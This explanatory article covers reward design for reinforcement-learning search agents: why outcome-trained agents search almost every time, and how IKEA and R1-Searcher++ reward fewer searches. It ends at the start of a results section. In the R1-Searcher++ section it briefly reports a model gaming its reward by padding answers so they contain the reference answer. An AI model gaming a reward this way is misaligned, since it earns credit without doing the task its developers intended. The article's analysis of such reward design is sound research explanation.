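# Rewards that train search agents to search only when they do not know the answer

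## Why search agents trained on correct answers search almost every time

A search agent is a language model that can query a search engine, read the results and continue reasoning before it answers. Search agents grew out of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents once and puts them in front of the question, and the model then writes an answer. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025), search agents differ in that the model decides when to search, what to ask and how to use the results, over several steps if needed.

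That control includes the choice not to search. A language model holds many facts in its weights (its *parametric knowledge*), and searching for one of those facts is mostly wasted effort. The line between what a given model can answer from memory and what it cannot is its *knowledge boundary*. When a question lies beyond that line, skipping the search usually leads to a wrong answer. Most of the search agents that researchers have trained by reinforcement learning since early 2025 received a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was right. That reward gave them no guidance on when to search, and they came to search almost every time. Later work has tried to fix this with rewards that favour answering from memory when that is good enough.

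To answer who was US president in the year Citibank was founded, an agent needs two facts, the year and the president's name. A good agent that doesn't know the year might search for it, find that the bank was founded in 1812, and then answer James Madison from memory. One complete attempt like this, including any searches, is called a *rollout*. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows two real rollouts for this question, from agents built on two different models. Both agents answered correctly, but only after searching again to find out who was president in 1812, which models of their size very probably knew.

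### How the training works

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, a program scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. An *outcome reward* scores only the final answer, so the number of searches does not affect it. The usual version is *exact match* (EM), which *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines as 1 if the answer equals a reference answer after normalisation (lower case, no punctuation) and 0 otherwise. Some teams instead use the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

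The most common training algorithm in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each training question it works as follows:

1. The model produces a group of G rollouts, say eight.
2. The program scores each one, giving rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

The outcome of these steps is the *advantage* of rollout i:

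Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Every token that the model wrote in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. The algorithm limits these changes in two ways. It stops rewarding further change once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction (often 20%) from its old value, and it adds a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

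For a search agent, the training code also has to leave retrieved passages out of the loss, because the model read those tokens but did not write them. Otherwise, the update would push the model towards imitating Wikipedia passages that appeared in successful rollouts. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports an average exact match of 0.431 for a 7-billion-parameter model with this masking and 0.343 without it.

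### Search-R1 and R1-Searcher

Most later work modifies Search-R1, a system from March 2025, or compares itself with it. The model writes its reasoning, queries and answer between labelled markers. When it closes a query, the software pauses generation, runs the search and inserts the top three passages. The prompt instructs the model to search if it finds that it lacks some knowledge, and allows any number of searches. The reward depends only on whether the answer exactly matches the reference answer. Jin and colleagues mostly used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward instead of using the group average. They also ran GRPO, which learned faster but tended to collapse late in training.

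With search, the 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 0.431 over seven question sets, against 0.276 for the same base model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine. The gap was widest on PopQA, at 0.457 against 0.202, and narrowest on TriviaQA, at 0.638 against 0.539, where the model without search scored highest. The agent made more and more searches as training went on.

R1-Searcher appeared in the same month and encourages search more directly. In its first stage, on 350 questions, the model receives a reward of 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct formatting, whatever it answers. The second stage drops the search reward and scores the answer by F1. The training questions are also hard to answer from memory, because Song and colleagues kept only those that an existing model with a search engine needed ten or more attempts to get right. A third early system,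 *ReSearch* (2025), used GRPO from the start and likewise gave the model no worked examples of reasoning to imitate.

R1-Searcher reports a counterexample in which a Llama model trained without the first stage stopped searching altogether and answered everything from memory. Outcome reward therefore reinforces whichever behaviour earns more reward at the start, which need not be search, and a model that cannot yet write a usable query earns little by searching.

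Later experiments mostly keep the Search-R1 set-up: Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and three passages per query. Training questions come from NQ and HotpotQA, two of the seven sets below, and testing covers all seven.

- **Natural Questions (NQ)** consists of real queries that people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia.
- **TriviaQA** collects trivia questions from websites.
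- **PopQA** turns entries in the Wikidata database into questions about, for example, a person's occupation or birthplace.
- **HotpotQA** asks questions that need evidence from more than one Wikipedia page.
- **2WikiMultiHopQA** builds multi-step questions from Wikidata relations according to fixed patterns.
- **MuSiQue** chains single-step questions together in a way that makes shortcuts hard.
- **Bamboogle** is a hand-written set of questions that combine separate facts, the Citibank question among them.

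The first three are *single-hop* (one fact is usually enough) and the other four are *multi-hop*.

### How outcome reward drives out recall

The way GRPO calculates advantages explains most of why these agents search almost every time. Suppose the model cannot answer a question from memory, and four of its eight rollouts search. Three of the searching rollouts are right, and one of the others is right by luck. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. The advantages sum to +2 for the searching rollouts and −2 for the others, so the update makes searching more likely. If the model knows the answer and all eight rollouts are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so needless searches are not penalized. The update favors answering from memory only on questions where the retrieved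 passages mislead the model. Because the same weights govern the decision on every question, a habit of searching learned on hard questions spreads to easy ones.

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent from scratch on outcome reward and tracked its searches, as groundwork for their own reward. The share of rollouts without any search fell to nearly zero by step 50. Meanwhile, redundant searches, which they define here as those the agent issues after it already has sufficient evidence, rose to about half of all searches. So the agent either lost or never acquired the ability to answer without searching and to stop once it had enough evidence.

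They trained agents on three base models with GRPO and an F1 reward, then looked only at the questions that each model could answer from memory. All three agents searched on 100% of these questions in all seven sets. The 7-billion-parameter agent made 2.94 searches per question on average. It made 2.26 even on TriviaQA, where its base model answers 55.7% of the questions correctly without a search engine.

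The same work also reports a much lower redundancy figure, 13 to 16% of searches. This figure counts a search as redundant only if the model's own answer to the query agrees with what the search returned. It is closer to a measure of whether the model could have recalled the answer than of whether it had already found enough information, so the two figures don't conflict. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach on the four multi-hop sets, asking each agent to answer its own queries from memory and the preceding text. Search-R1 could have done without 27.7% of its search steps, and R1-Searcher without 20.2%.

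Agents trained on correct answers search often, though not always, and they often search poorly. Tang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent searched on 82.8% of the questions it could have answered from memory, ranging from 64.3% on Bamboogle to 97.9% on NQ. Wang and colleagues found that in 23% of rollouts, a 3-billion-parameter agent trained on exact match alone did not search, repeated a query, or wrote a malformed one.

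### What searching too much and too little costs

*Over-search* is searching when memory, or evidence already found, is enough. Its most obvious effect is to waste time and money, because generation stops while the search runs and the model then has to read the passages. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) measure this by adding the tokens a model writes, a quarter of the tokens it reads, and 500 for each search, then dividing the total by the number of correct responses. Across nine off-the-shelf models, the average doubled with search, from 382 to 765. It was 3.6 times as high with a noisy document collection as with current Wikipedia, because the models kept searching.

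The models' accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. But half of the test questions had no answer, for example because they rested on a false premise or asked about the future. On those questions, the models correctly declined to answer 47.7% of the time, down from 54.7%.

Searching can also make a model get questions wrong that it could have answered without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six recent models on hard web-research questions. With no search tool, the models solved 26.1% of the questions on average within four attempts. When they searched a fixed library from which everything supporting the right answer had been removed, leaving only irrelevant or misleading documents, they solved 6.2%, and one model dropped from 44.5% to 8.0%. Few real search engines fail that completely, so this is closer to a worst case than to a typical loss. Still, none of the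 six models reliably ignored the useless results and kept its first answer.

*Under-search*, answering from memory when the model does not know, does a simpler kind of harm because the user gets a false answer with no sign that it is a guess. Wu and colleagues checked the steps that agents took without searching and found that 34% were wrong for Search-R1 and 63% for R1-Searcher. Some of those errors presumably came from bad reasoning over passages the agents had already retrieved, so the figures are best read as upper limits on under-search. On harder questions, agents can rarely answer from memory. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) looked at 366 questions on which some agents retrieved the key evidence and others did not. The agents that found it were right 73.8% of the time, and the rest were right 2.2% of the time.

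The same agent can search when it already knows the answer and fail to search when it doesn't, as Search-R1 and R1-Searcher both did. A reward that only makes searching rarer would therefore fix the first fault and may well worsen the second.

### Fewer searches, selectivity and calibration

Papers in this area tend to report that agents search less and describe this as better awareness of the knowledge boundary. But search count, selectivity and calibration are different properties. *Selectivity* is how much more often an agent searches on questions it cannot answer from memory than on those it can. *Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

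An invented example shows how much the first two can differ. A model gets 200 questions, knows the answers to 100 of them, and can search at most once per question. Searching finds the right answer to 70% of the questions it doesn't know and never makes it get a known one wrong. If it guesses on a question it doesn't know, it is always wrong.

| Agent | Searches on 100 known | Searches on 100 unknown | Total searches | Selectivity | Right answers out of 200 |
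|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always searches | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 points | 170 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 points | 135 |
| Searches mostly when it does not know | 10 | 90 | 100 | 80 points | 163 |

The agent that tosses a coin makes half as many searches but is no better at choosing when to search. In this example, the drop in accuracy reveals the problem, but with a different mix of questions it might be hard to notice. If the model knew the answers to 180 of the 200 questions, tossing a coin would halve the searches and lower the score only from 194 to 187, or 3.5 percentage points.

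An agent can also make fewer searches because it searches better, without changing when it relies on memory. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* reports that, on questions where some agents succeeded and others failed, the successful ones made 14 fewer searches on average and found the key evidence far more often.

Measuring selectivity requires the search rates on both known and unknown questions. Tang and colleagues' measure of needless searching gives only the rate on known questions. That is enough for their outcome-trained agents, which search on 100% of known questions. They cannot search more often on unknown ones, so their selectivity is zero at best. But if an agent searches on half of the known questions, that rate alone cannot show whether it is selective, because an agent that decides by coin toss would have the same rate.

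An agent could estimate its chances of being right perfectly and still search every time, so good calibration doesn't guarantee selectivity. An agent can also be selective without being well calibrated, and the usual question sets make this fairly easy. Without search, the 7-billion-parameter base model in the SAAS experiments gets 55.7% of TriviaQA right but only 8.8% of MuSiQue. An agent that skipped search on short trivia questions and searched on long, many-part ones would therefore look selective over the pooled sets, without checking whether it remembered any particular fact. Selectivity within a single question set is better evidence, because question style is less of a clue to difficulty there.

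## IKEA: a bonus for fewer searches and a small reward for trying a search

To reduce over-search, Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent*, trained an agent called IKEA with a higher reward for right answers that took fewer searches. Because that bonus alone could make under-search worse, they added a much smaller reward for having searched when the answer is wrong. They also trained on an even mix of questions that the model probably could and could not answer from memory. They conclude that IKEA learns the limits of its own knowledge. All four versions they trained search less than Search-R1 and answer more questions correctly, but only one searches much less on questions it can probably answer from memory.

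### The reward

A rollout that breaks the required format gets −1. The reward of any other rollout is

R = r_ans + r_kb

The first part, r_ans, is 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. The second part, the "knowledge boundary reward", depends on both the answer and the number of searches, RT:

- If the answer is right, r_kb = 0.6 × (1 − RT/3).
- If the answer is wrong and the agent did not search, r_kb = 0.
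- If the answer is wrong and the agent searched at least once, r_kb = 0.05.

Here 0.6 is the largest possible bonus and 3 is the maximum number of searches. Huang and colleagues reason that a wrong answer suggests the model is unsure of the facts, so the reward should then encourage searching. They keep the reward for trying a search, 0.05, far below 0.6 so that the agent does not learn to search too much.

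A right answer therefore earns 1.6 without a search, 1.4 after one, 1.2 after two and 1.0 after three. Suppose that an agent makes four attempts at the question of who was US president when Citibank was founded:

| Rollout | Searches | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the year and the president | 0 | right | 1.6 | +1.26 |
| Looks up the year, then the president | 2 | right | 1.2 | +0.69 |
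| Guesses the year and gets it wrong | 0 | wrong | 0 | −1.01 |
| Looks up the year but misreads the passage | 1 | wrong | 0.05 | −0.94 |

Here, the reward depends far more on whether the answer is right than on how the agent found it. Training makes both correct rollouts more likely, and the one answered from memory gets the larger increase. The reward for trying a search barely reduces the penalty for a wrong answer.

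Small reward differences due to searching have a larger effect when all the rollouts for a question are right or all are wrong, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If every rollout is right and half of them searched once, the rewards are 1.6 for answering from memory and 1.4 for searching. The standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. IKEA's reward therefore discourages needless searches in this case, whereas a plain outcome reward would make all of these advantages zero.

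The same arithmetic applies when every rollout is wrong. If half of them searched, those get a reward of 0.05 and the rest get 0. The standard deviation is 0.025, so the advantages are again +1 and −1, with +1 now going to the rollouts that searched. Any positive reward would produce the same advantages, so setting it at 0.05 doesn't keep its effect small on questions that the agent never gets right.

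The formula doesn't depend on whether the model knows the answer, so that information has to come from comparing rollouts. On a question the model reliably knows, the rollouts without search earn the most, and on one it doesn't know, usually only the searching rollouts are right. On questions in between, guessing from memory can earn a higher reward on average even if searching would be somewhat more accurate. The reward also ignores which facts the agent looked up. Huang and colleagues want the agent to break a question into parts and decide for each part whether it knows the answer, but an agent that looks up the part it knows and correctly guesses the other gets the same 1.4 as one that does the reverse.

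Like the bonus, the prompt encourages fewer searches. It tells the model to recall what it knows first and to search only when it meets a clear gap or uncertainty, and it describes zero searches as "preferable". Search-R1's prompt has no such preference, so a comparison between the two agents tests the effect of the prompt as well as the reward.

### Easy and hard training questions

Huang and colleagues expected the agent to stop searching altogether if the model could answer every training question from memory, because answering without search would usually earn a higher reward. If it could answer none of them from memory, they expected it to search on every question. They therefore used equal numbers of questions that the model could and could not answer from memory.

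To sort the questions, they gave the model three worked examples of step-by-step reasoning and had it answer each question N times without search. They labelled a question "easy" if at least one of the N answers was right and "hard" if none was. This is a generous test of knowledge, since one lucky guess is enough to pass. They used the labels only to choose questions for the training set, not to calculate the reward.

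The training set had 4,000 easy and 4,000 hard questions from each of NQ and HotpotQA. Training ran for 120 updates, each on 256 questions with 16 rollouts per question, so it covered each question about twice. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose gradually over the first 90 updates and was at its full value for only the last 30.

For testing, Huang and colleagues built easy and hard subsets of 512 questions each from NQ, HotpotQA, PopQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki). None of the training data came from PopQA or 2Wiki. This split between easy and hard questions allows a check for selective searching within a single question set.

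The labels marking test questions as easy or hard came from the 3-billion-parameter (3B) model, even for testing the 7-billion-parameter (7B) agents. The labels still seem to separate the questions a 7B model can mostly answer from the rest, since one trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine answered 64% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones.

### One selective agent out of four

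Huang and colleagues trained IKEA from Qwen2.5 models of two sizes, each in a base version and an "Instruct" version that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Each pair of numbers below gives the average searches per question, first on the easy subset and then on the hard one.

| Agent | NQ | HotpotQA | PopQA | 2Wiki | All searches | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKEA, 7B Instruct | 0.59 / 0.89 | 0.60 / 1.20 | 0.56 / 1.09 | 0.93 / 1.38 | 0.91 | 50.05 |
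| IKEA, 7B base | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.01 / 1.08 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.03 / 1.23 | 1.04 | 51.10 |
| IKEA, 3B Instruct | 1.00 / 1.02 | 1.04 / 1.13 | 1.00 / 1.02 | 1.15 / 1.21 | 1.07 | 48.41 |
| IKEA, 3B base | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.05 / 1.14 | 1.00 / 1.02 | 1.19 / 1.39 | 1.10 | 48.58 |
| Search-R1, 7B Instruct | 1.34 / 1.51 | 2.00 / 2.07 | 1.24 / 1.51 | 2.67 / 2.47 | 1.85 | 45.00 |
| Search-R1, 7B base | 1.19 / 1.34 | 1.78 / 1.77 | 1.16 / 1.30 | 2.38 / 2.13 | 1.63 | 47.85 |
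| Search-R1, 3B Instruct | 1.17 / 1.30 | 1.86 / 1.88 | 1.22 / 1.53 | 2.16 / 2.00 | 1.64 | 45.90 |

The 7B Instruct agent behaves as intended. It makes half as many searches as the matching Search-R1 agent, scores five points higher, and searches less on easy questions than on hard ones in all four sets. It averages 0.59 searches per easy NQ question, so it answered at least 41% of those questions without searching. How selective it is is somewhat uncertain, because these figures are average search counts, not the share of questions on which the agent searched. For instance, some of the gap between easy and hard questions on HotpotQA may come from second searches on the hard ones.

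The other three agents search about once on nearly every question, easy or hard. On NQ and PopQA, their averages lie between 1.00 and 1.02 on all the subsets. They probably learned a fixed habit of searching once and then answering, since a mixture of no searches and two would be unlikely to average so close to 1.00 for all three agents. With this habit, they make about a third fewer searches than Search-R1, but with no apparent judgment about what the model knows. The number of searches depends more on difficulty in the 3B Instruct version of Search-R1 than in its IKEA counterpart. The Search-R1 version averages 0.31 more searches on hard PopQA questions than on easy ones, compared with 0.02 more for the IKEA version.

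A rough calculation suggests why the habit is stable. Huang and colleagues also trained the 3B Instruct model to answer without a search engine, and it got 59.77% of the easy NQ questions right. At 1.6 per right answer, never searching would earn an average of 0.96. The IKEA agent searched once on these questions and got 72.46% right, which earns 1.03. On the easy HotpotQA questions the figures are 0.93 and 0.99. So on both training sets, always searching once pays better than never searching, even on the questions labelled easy. An agent that could tell which of these questions it really knew would earn more than either, but it would have to learn a much finer distinction. (On PopQA the two habits pay about the same, and on 2Wiki never searching pays better, but the agent never trained on those sets.)

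This doesn't explain why the 7B Instruct agent escaped the habit and the 7B base agent did not. With one training run for each, the cause could be a difference between the starting models or chance. Training length matters too. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a 3B agent trained with the original settings made 1.06 searches per question and was barely selective, and that training with the paper's own settings made it much more selective.

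The 7B base agent scored about a point higher than the selective agent while searching once on almost every question, so the benefit of selectivity was 0.13 fewer searches per question. The selective agent's five-point lead over Search-R1 is also due in large part to a weak baseline. About three of those points come from 2Wiki, where the 7B Instruct version of Search-R1 answered only 35.35% of the easy questions correctly, well below the 3B version's 51.17%. The lead over the 7B base version of Search-R1 is 2.2 points.

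FLARE, an untrained method tested in the same experiments, shows that a model can search selectively and still answer few hard questions correctly. FLARE makes a model search whenever it assigns a low probability to words in the sentence it is about to write. With the 7B model, FLARE searched 0.11 times per easy PopQA question and 0.67 times per hard one, a sharper contrast than any IKEA agent achieved. But it answered only 3.13% of the hard questions correctly, compared with 31.64% for a program that always searches once. Huang and colleagues conclude that word probabilities are a poor trigger for search. The search counts suggest a different problem, since the trigger did respond to difficulty but the model gained almost nothing from its searches.

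The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes IKEA as teaching an agent to search only when its own knowledge falls short, whereas Lin and colleagues' survey of search agents classifies its reward under search efficiency. The efficiency description fits all four agents, but the stronger claim about searching only when knowledge falls short fits at most one.

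### Removing the reward terms

Huang and colleagues retrained the 3B Instruct agent four times to find out what each part of the design contributes. Two runs removed parts of the reward, and two used different training questions. The easy and hard columns in the table below are averages over the four question sets.

| 3B Instruct agent | Searches, easy | Searches, hard | EM, easy | EM, hard | EM, all |
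|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full IKEA | 1.05 | 1.10 | 70.4 | 26.5 | 48.4 |
| No reward for trying a search | 0.56 | 0.97 | 65.7 | 25.8 | 45.8 (printed as 43.17) |
| No bonus and no reward for trying | 1.77 | 1.94 | 67.7 | 29.4 | 48.6 |
| Full reward, easy questions only | 0.27 | 0.72 | 66.6 | 19.9 | 43.3 |
| Full reward, hard questions only | 1.41 | 1.47 | 63.0 | 29.4 | 46.2 (printed as 41.89) |

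Two of the overall scores differ from the published ones because the paper almost certainly has two decimal slips. It gives an exact match of 0.21% on hard 2Wiki questions for the agent with no reward for trying a search, and 0.35% on hard PopQA questions for the agent trained only on hard ones. Each subset has 512 questions, so one right answer is 0.20% and two are 0.39%, which makes both printed percentages impossible. Read as proportions, they would be 21% and 35%, which are possible and close to what the full agent scored on the same questions. The published averages include the slips. Correcting them reduces the drop in average score from removing the small reward from 5.2 points to 2.6, and the drop from training only on hard questions from 6.5 points to 2.2. The average search count for the agent with no reward for trying a search also looks wrong, since the paper prints 0.89 but the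 eight entries average 0.76.

Without the two extra terms, the reward depends only on correctness and format. The agent trained this way made 1.86 searches per question, against 1.07 for the full version, and was just as accurate. Huang and colleagues give no error bars, because repeating the runs would have been too expensive, but a gap of 0.15 points in accuracy on 4,096 test questions is too small to be meaningful. So for this model the extra terms cut searches by about 40% without lowering overall accuracy. The agent trained without them still beats the 3B Instruct version of Search-R1 by 2.7 points, so IKEA's lead must come from something else, perhaps the prompt or the choice of training questions.

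Although the averages are equal, the full reward raised accuracy on easy questions by 2.6 points and lowered it on hard ones by 2.9. Accuracy on hard NQ questions fell by 3.1 points, but the largest losses were on the multi-hop sets, with hard HotpotQA dropping from 25.59% to 20.11% and hard 2Wiki from 25.20% to 20.70%. The extra terms reduced the average number of searches per hard multi-hop question from more than two to a little more than one. The bonus shrinks with a second search whether or not the question needs one, and on these questions the second search often seems to have been useful.

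Removing only the small reward for trying a search made the agent more selective. It averaged 0.56 searches per easy question and 0.97 per hard one, compared with 1.05 and 1.10 for the full version. Huang and colleagues see this as a failure in which the agent increasingly answers from memory even when a question requires outside knowledge. The results on hard NQ questions partly support this view, since searches fell to 0.68 per question and accuracy dropped by 2.5 points. But on the other three hard sets the agent still averaged at least one search per question, and with the decimal slip corrected, its accuracy across all hard questions fell by less than a point. Nearly all of the loss was on easy questions, where accuracy fell by 4.6 points. One right answer in N tries did not mean the agent could reliably answer from memory, and searching had been correcting some of its wrong guesses.

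GRPO's reward scaling probably explains how a term worth 0.05 could make this much difference. Even with search, the 3B agents get only about a quarter to a third of hard questions right, so all 16 rollouts must fail on many training questions. With the small reward, each of these questions pushes the agent at full strength towards searching, whereas without it all the rewards are zero and the question has no effect. As with outcome reward, this push can carry over to questions whose answers the model knows. The small reward also doesn't depend on whether the search helped or how many searches there were, so a single search is enough to earn it. That fits the three agents that search once on nearly every question.

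If this is right, lowering the value from 0.05 to 0.01 would change little on those questions, but removing the division by the standard deviation might change a lot. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that finding good constants may take a systematic search, but in their experiments they only switch the terms on and off.

### Training on only easy or only hard questions

The retraining runs with different questions partly confirm the prediction behind the 1:1 mix. When trained only on hard questions, the agent searched about 1.4 times per question, with almost no difference between easy and hard ones. It scored 2.9 points higher than the full version on hard questions and 7.3 points lower on easy ones. The worst result was on easy 2Wiki questions, where it searched twice per question and scored 46.09%, against 59.37% for the full version. The extra searching apparently lowered accuracy there,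 since the 3B model trained without a search engine got 57.81% of the same questions right.

As expected, the agent trained only on easy questions searched little, averaging 0.49 searches per question. It searched 0.29 times per easy question and 0.80 times per hard one on PopQA, and 0.34 and 0.84 times on HotpotQA. It therefore distinguished hard questions from easy ones far better than the agent trained on an even mix, even though it never saw a "hard" question in training. Presumably the model could not reliably answer some of the easy questions from memory, and training on them may have been enough to keep it searching when it was unsure.

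This 3B agent still searched too little. It answered at least 20% of hard PopQA questions and 46% of hard NQ questions without searching, and its accuracy on hard questions fell from 26.5% to 19.9%. For the 3B model, both changes that made IKEA more selective also made it less accurate. In these experiments, only the 7B Instruct agent became selective while staying well ahead of Search-R1.

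## R1-Searcher++: rewarding the correct attempt that searched least

IKEA scores every rollout on the same scale of zero to three searches, so a question that needs two lookups can never get the full bonus. R1-Searcher++, which Song and colleagues released in May 2025 as the successor to R1-Searcher, instead compares the model's attempts at the same question and gives a bonus to the correct ones that searched least. Training also teaches the model the facts it has looked up, which moves its knowledge boundary during training. The team presented a revised version, renamed *Smart-Searcher*, at the EMNLP conference that November (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025).

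### Fine-tuning on recall and search

R1-Searcher++ begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate finished examples, whereas R1-Searcher began by rewarding the model for searching at all. The prompt tells the model to split a question into parts and, for each part, either write what it remembers between recall tags or write a query between search tags. Like IKEA's prompt, this one favours memory, telling the model to prioritise its internal knowledge and to search only when "genuinely necessary".

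To make the examples, Song and colleagues sampled solutions without help from a stronger model and kept only correct ones that used both kinds of tag properly. That left 720 examples from HotpotQA and 85 from 2Wiki. They made six passes over these examples when training the model.

This stage teaches the agent the format but little about when to search. After it, the agent averaged 0.94 searches per question on Bamboogle and got only 45.6% of the answers right. On MuSiQue, it averaged 1.03 searches and got only 19.4% right. (For all accuracy figures from this work, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers against the references.) Song and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning alone makes the model rely too heavily on memory. Since every example contained at least one recall and one search, the agent may also have been copying that pattern.

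### The three rewards

The second stage is reinforcement learning on 8,142 questions from the same two sets, with 16 rollouts per question and at most eight searches per rollout. Each rollout's reward is a sum:

R = R_format + R_answer + R_group

- R_format is 0 if the rollout follows the format and −2 if it does not. Writing made-up search results without calling the search engine counts as a violation.
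- R_answer is 1 if the reference answer appears somewhere in the model's final answer and that answer has at most ten words. Otherwise it is 0.
- R_group is 2σ², capped at 2, if the rollout is right and no other right rollout for the question used fewer searches. Otherwise it is 0. Here σ² is the variance of the number of searches across the question's rollouts.

Song and colleagues added the ten-word limit because the model learned to pad its answers, sometimes putting its entire response inside the answer tags. A longer answer is more likely to contain the reference answer. The longest reference answer in their data has eight words, so the limit doesn't exclude any correct short answer.

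Suppose that the agent makes four attempts at the Citibank question, with one, two, two and zero searches. The variance is 0.6875, so the bonus is 1.375. Who gets it depends on whether the attempt without a search happens to be right:

| Rollout | Searches | Reward if the guess is wrong | Reward if the guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the year, recalls the president | 1 | 2.375 | 1 |
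| Looks up the year, then the president | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Searches for the whole question, then the year | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Guesses the year, recalls the president | 0 | 0 | 2.375 |

In the first case, the reward favours exactly the behaviour that Song and colleagues want. In the second, a lucky guess sets the minimum at zero, and the rollout that checked the year and recalled the president earns no more than the ones that searched twice. Such luck is easy to come by here. James Madison was president from 1809 to 1817, so an agent that wrongly places Citibank's founding in 1815 still gives the right answer. (In the paper's own example, the untrained model guessed 1818 and missed.)

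These figures follow the formula, which bases the bonus on the variance of the search counts over all rollouts. The accompanying text instead describes the standard deviation over correct rollouts only. When the guess is wrong, the best rollout's bonus is 1.38 by the formula and 0.94 by the text. It would be 0.44 if the variance covered only correct rollouts, so including the failed guess triples the bonus for searching less, even though that failure is some evidence that the question needed a search.

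### When the bonus is large

If all 16 rollouts search equally often, the variance in search counts is zero and no rollout gets a bonus, even if none of the searches was needed. Song and colleagues argue that this variance reflects how necessary searching is. In the EMNLP version, they add that using the variance stops the incentive from degrading late in training, when search counts converge and every rollout would otherwise get the same bonus.

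A bonus that every rollout collects is useless, but scaling the bonus by the variance in search counts can also weaken the incentive when only some rollouts would collect it. If all 16 rollouts are correct and 15 search twice while one searches once, that one's bonus is only 0.12, compared with 0.5 if the rollouts were evenly split between one search and two. If 15 rollouts search once and one searches eight times, the bonus for the 15 hits the cap of 2. The largest bonuses therefore go to questions on which the agent's number of searches varies most, which are not necessarily the ones it can answer from memory.

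The training algorithm, REINFORCE++, normalizes rewards across the whole batch, here 1,024 rollouts on 64 questions, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A single lucky guess that earns an extra 0.12 therefore has little influence. GRPO compares a rollout only with others for the same question, so it would scale up that bonus if all the other rollouts were also correct.

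The reward can still favour guessing, because the bonus can be twice as large as the reward for being right. If half of the 16 rollouts answer from memory and the other half search twice, the number of searches has a variance of 1, which makes the bonus 2. If memory is right 25% of the time and searching 60%, rollouts that answer from memory average a reward of 0.75 and those that search average 0.72. The update would slightly favour answering from memory, even though it is much less accurate. IKEA's formula would clearly favour searching, because it gives the same rollouts an average of 0.40 for memory and 0.74 for searching.

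A correct answer without search can come from reliable knowledge or from a lucky guess, as Sun, Wu and Mao (2026) point out in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, and the group reward scores both the same. In one example that Song and colleagues chose to show successful recall, the question asks which case came to court first, *Miller v. California* or *Gates v. Collier*. The agent said from memory that the US Supreme Court decided *Miller* in 1968 and *Gates* in 1972, and answered *Miller*, which matches the reference. But the court decided *Miller* in 1973. If the agent had remembered that date and still placed *Gates* in 1972, it would have given the wrong answer. In training, this rollout would have counted as a correct answer with zero searches, the result the reward ranks highest.

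### Training the model on what it looked up

Song and colleagues compare their agent to a person who looks something up and then remembers it. Ordinary reinforcement learning does little of this, since the loss leaves out the retrieved passages. They therefore added a *memorisation loss*, which works in four steps:

1. The training code takes correct rollouts and extracts the passages that the agent retrieved.
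2. A separate model, the Rewriter, receives the question and those passages and writes a solution that makes no searches and presents every fact as something remembered.
3. The code discards rewritten solutions whose final answer is wrong.
4. The agent trains on the rest by imitation, seeing only the question and not the passages.

The total loss is L = −J + 0.1 × L_M, where J is the reinforcement learning objective and L_M is the average negative log-probability, per token, that the agent assigns to the rewritten solutions. Song and colleagues keep the weight at 0.1 so that the agent does not learn to ignore the search engine.

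In one example, the agent searched for Germany's fourth largest city and then for that city's original name. The rewritten solution instead recalls from internal knowledge that the city is Cologne and that the Romans called it Colonia Claudia Ara Agrippinensium. If the agent learns these facts, it no longer needs to search to answer the question. Such training would gradually make IKEA's labels of easy and hard questions out of date. The group reward doesn't have this problem because it uses fresh rollouts from the current model.

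The loss could also make the agent guess more. Each rewritten solution shows the agent claiming to remember something on a question where it had just chosen to search, so it may learn to sound confident faster than it learns the facts. Song and colleagues also assume that the retrieved information is entirely correct, and their filter checks only the final answer, so a solution with a false intermediate fact can pass.

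The EMNLP version tests whether the agent remembers its training material. R1-Searcher++ searched less on questions it had seen, averaging 1.04 searches on 200 HotpotQA training questions and 1.44 on test questions. R1-Searcher showed no such drop, averaging 2.22 and 2.18. R1-Searcher++ was 6.3 points more accurate on the training questions than on the test questions, but the difference for R1-Searcher was 6.8 points, so memorising doesn't seem to have improved accuracy. The test can't show how much of the drop in searches comes from the memorisation loss, since the group reward acted on the same questions. Comparing the agent with a version trained without the memorisation loss would have separated the two effects.

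### Accuracy and search counts

Song and colleagues tested on 500 questions each from HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue, and on all 125 Bamboogle questions. They included no single-hop sets, where answering from memory would help most. All the agents use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a 2019 copy of Wikipedia. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then searches per question.

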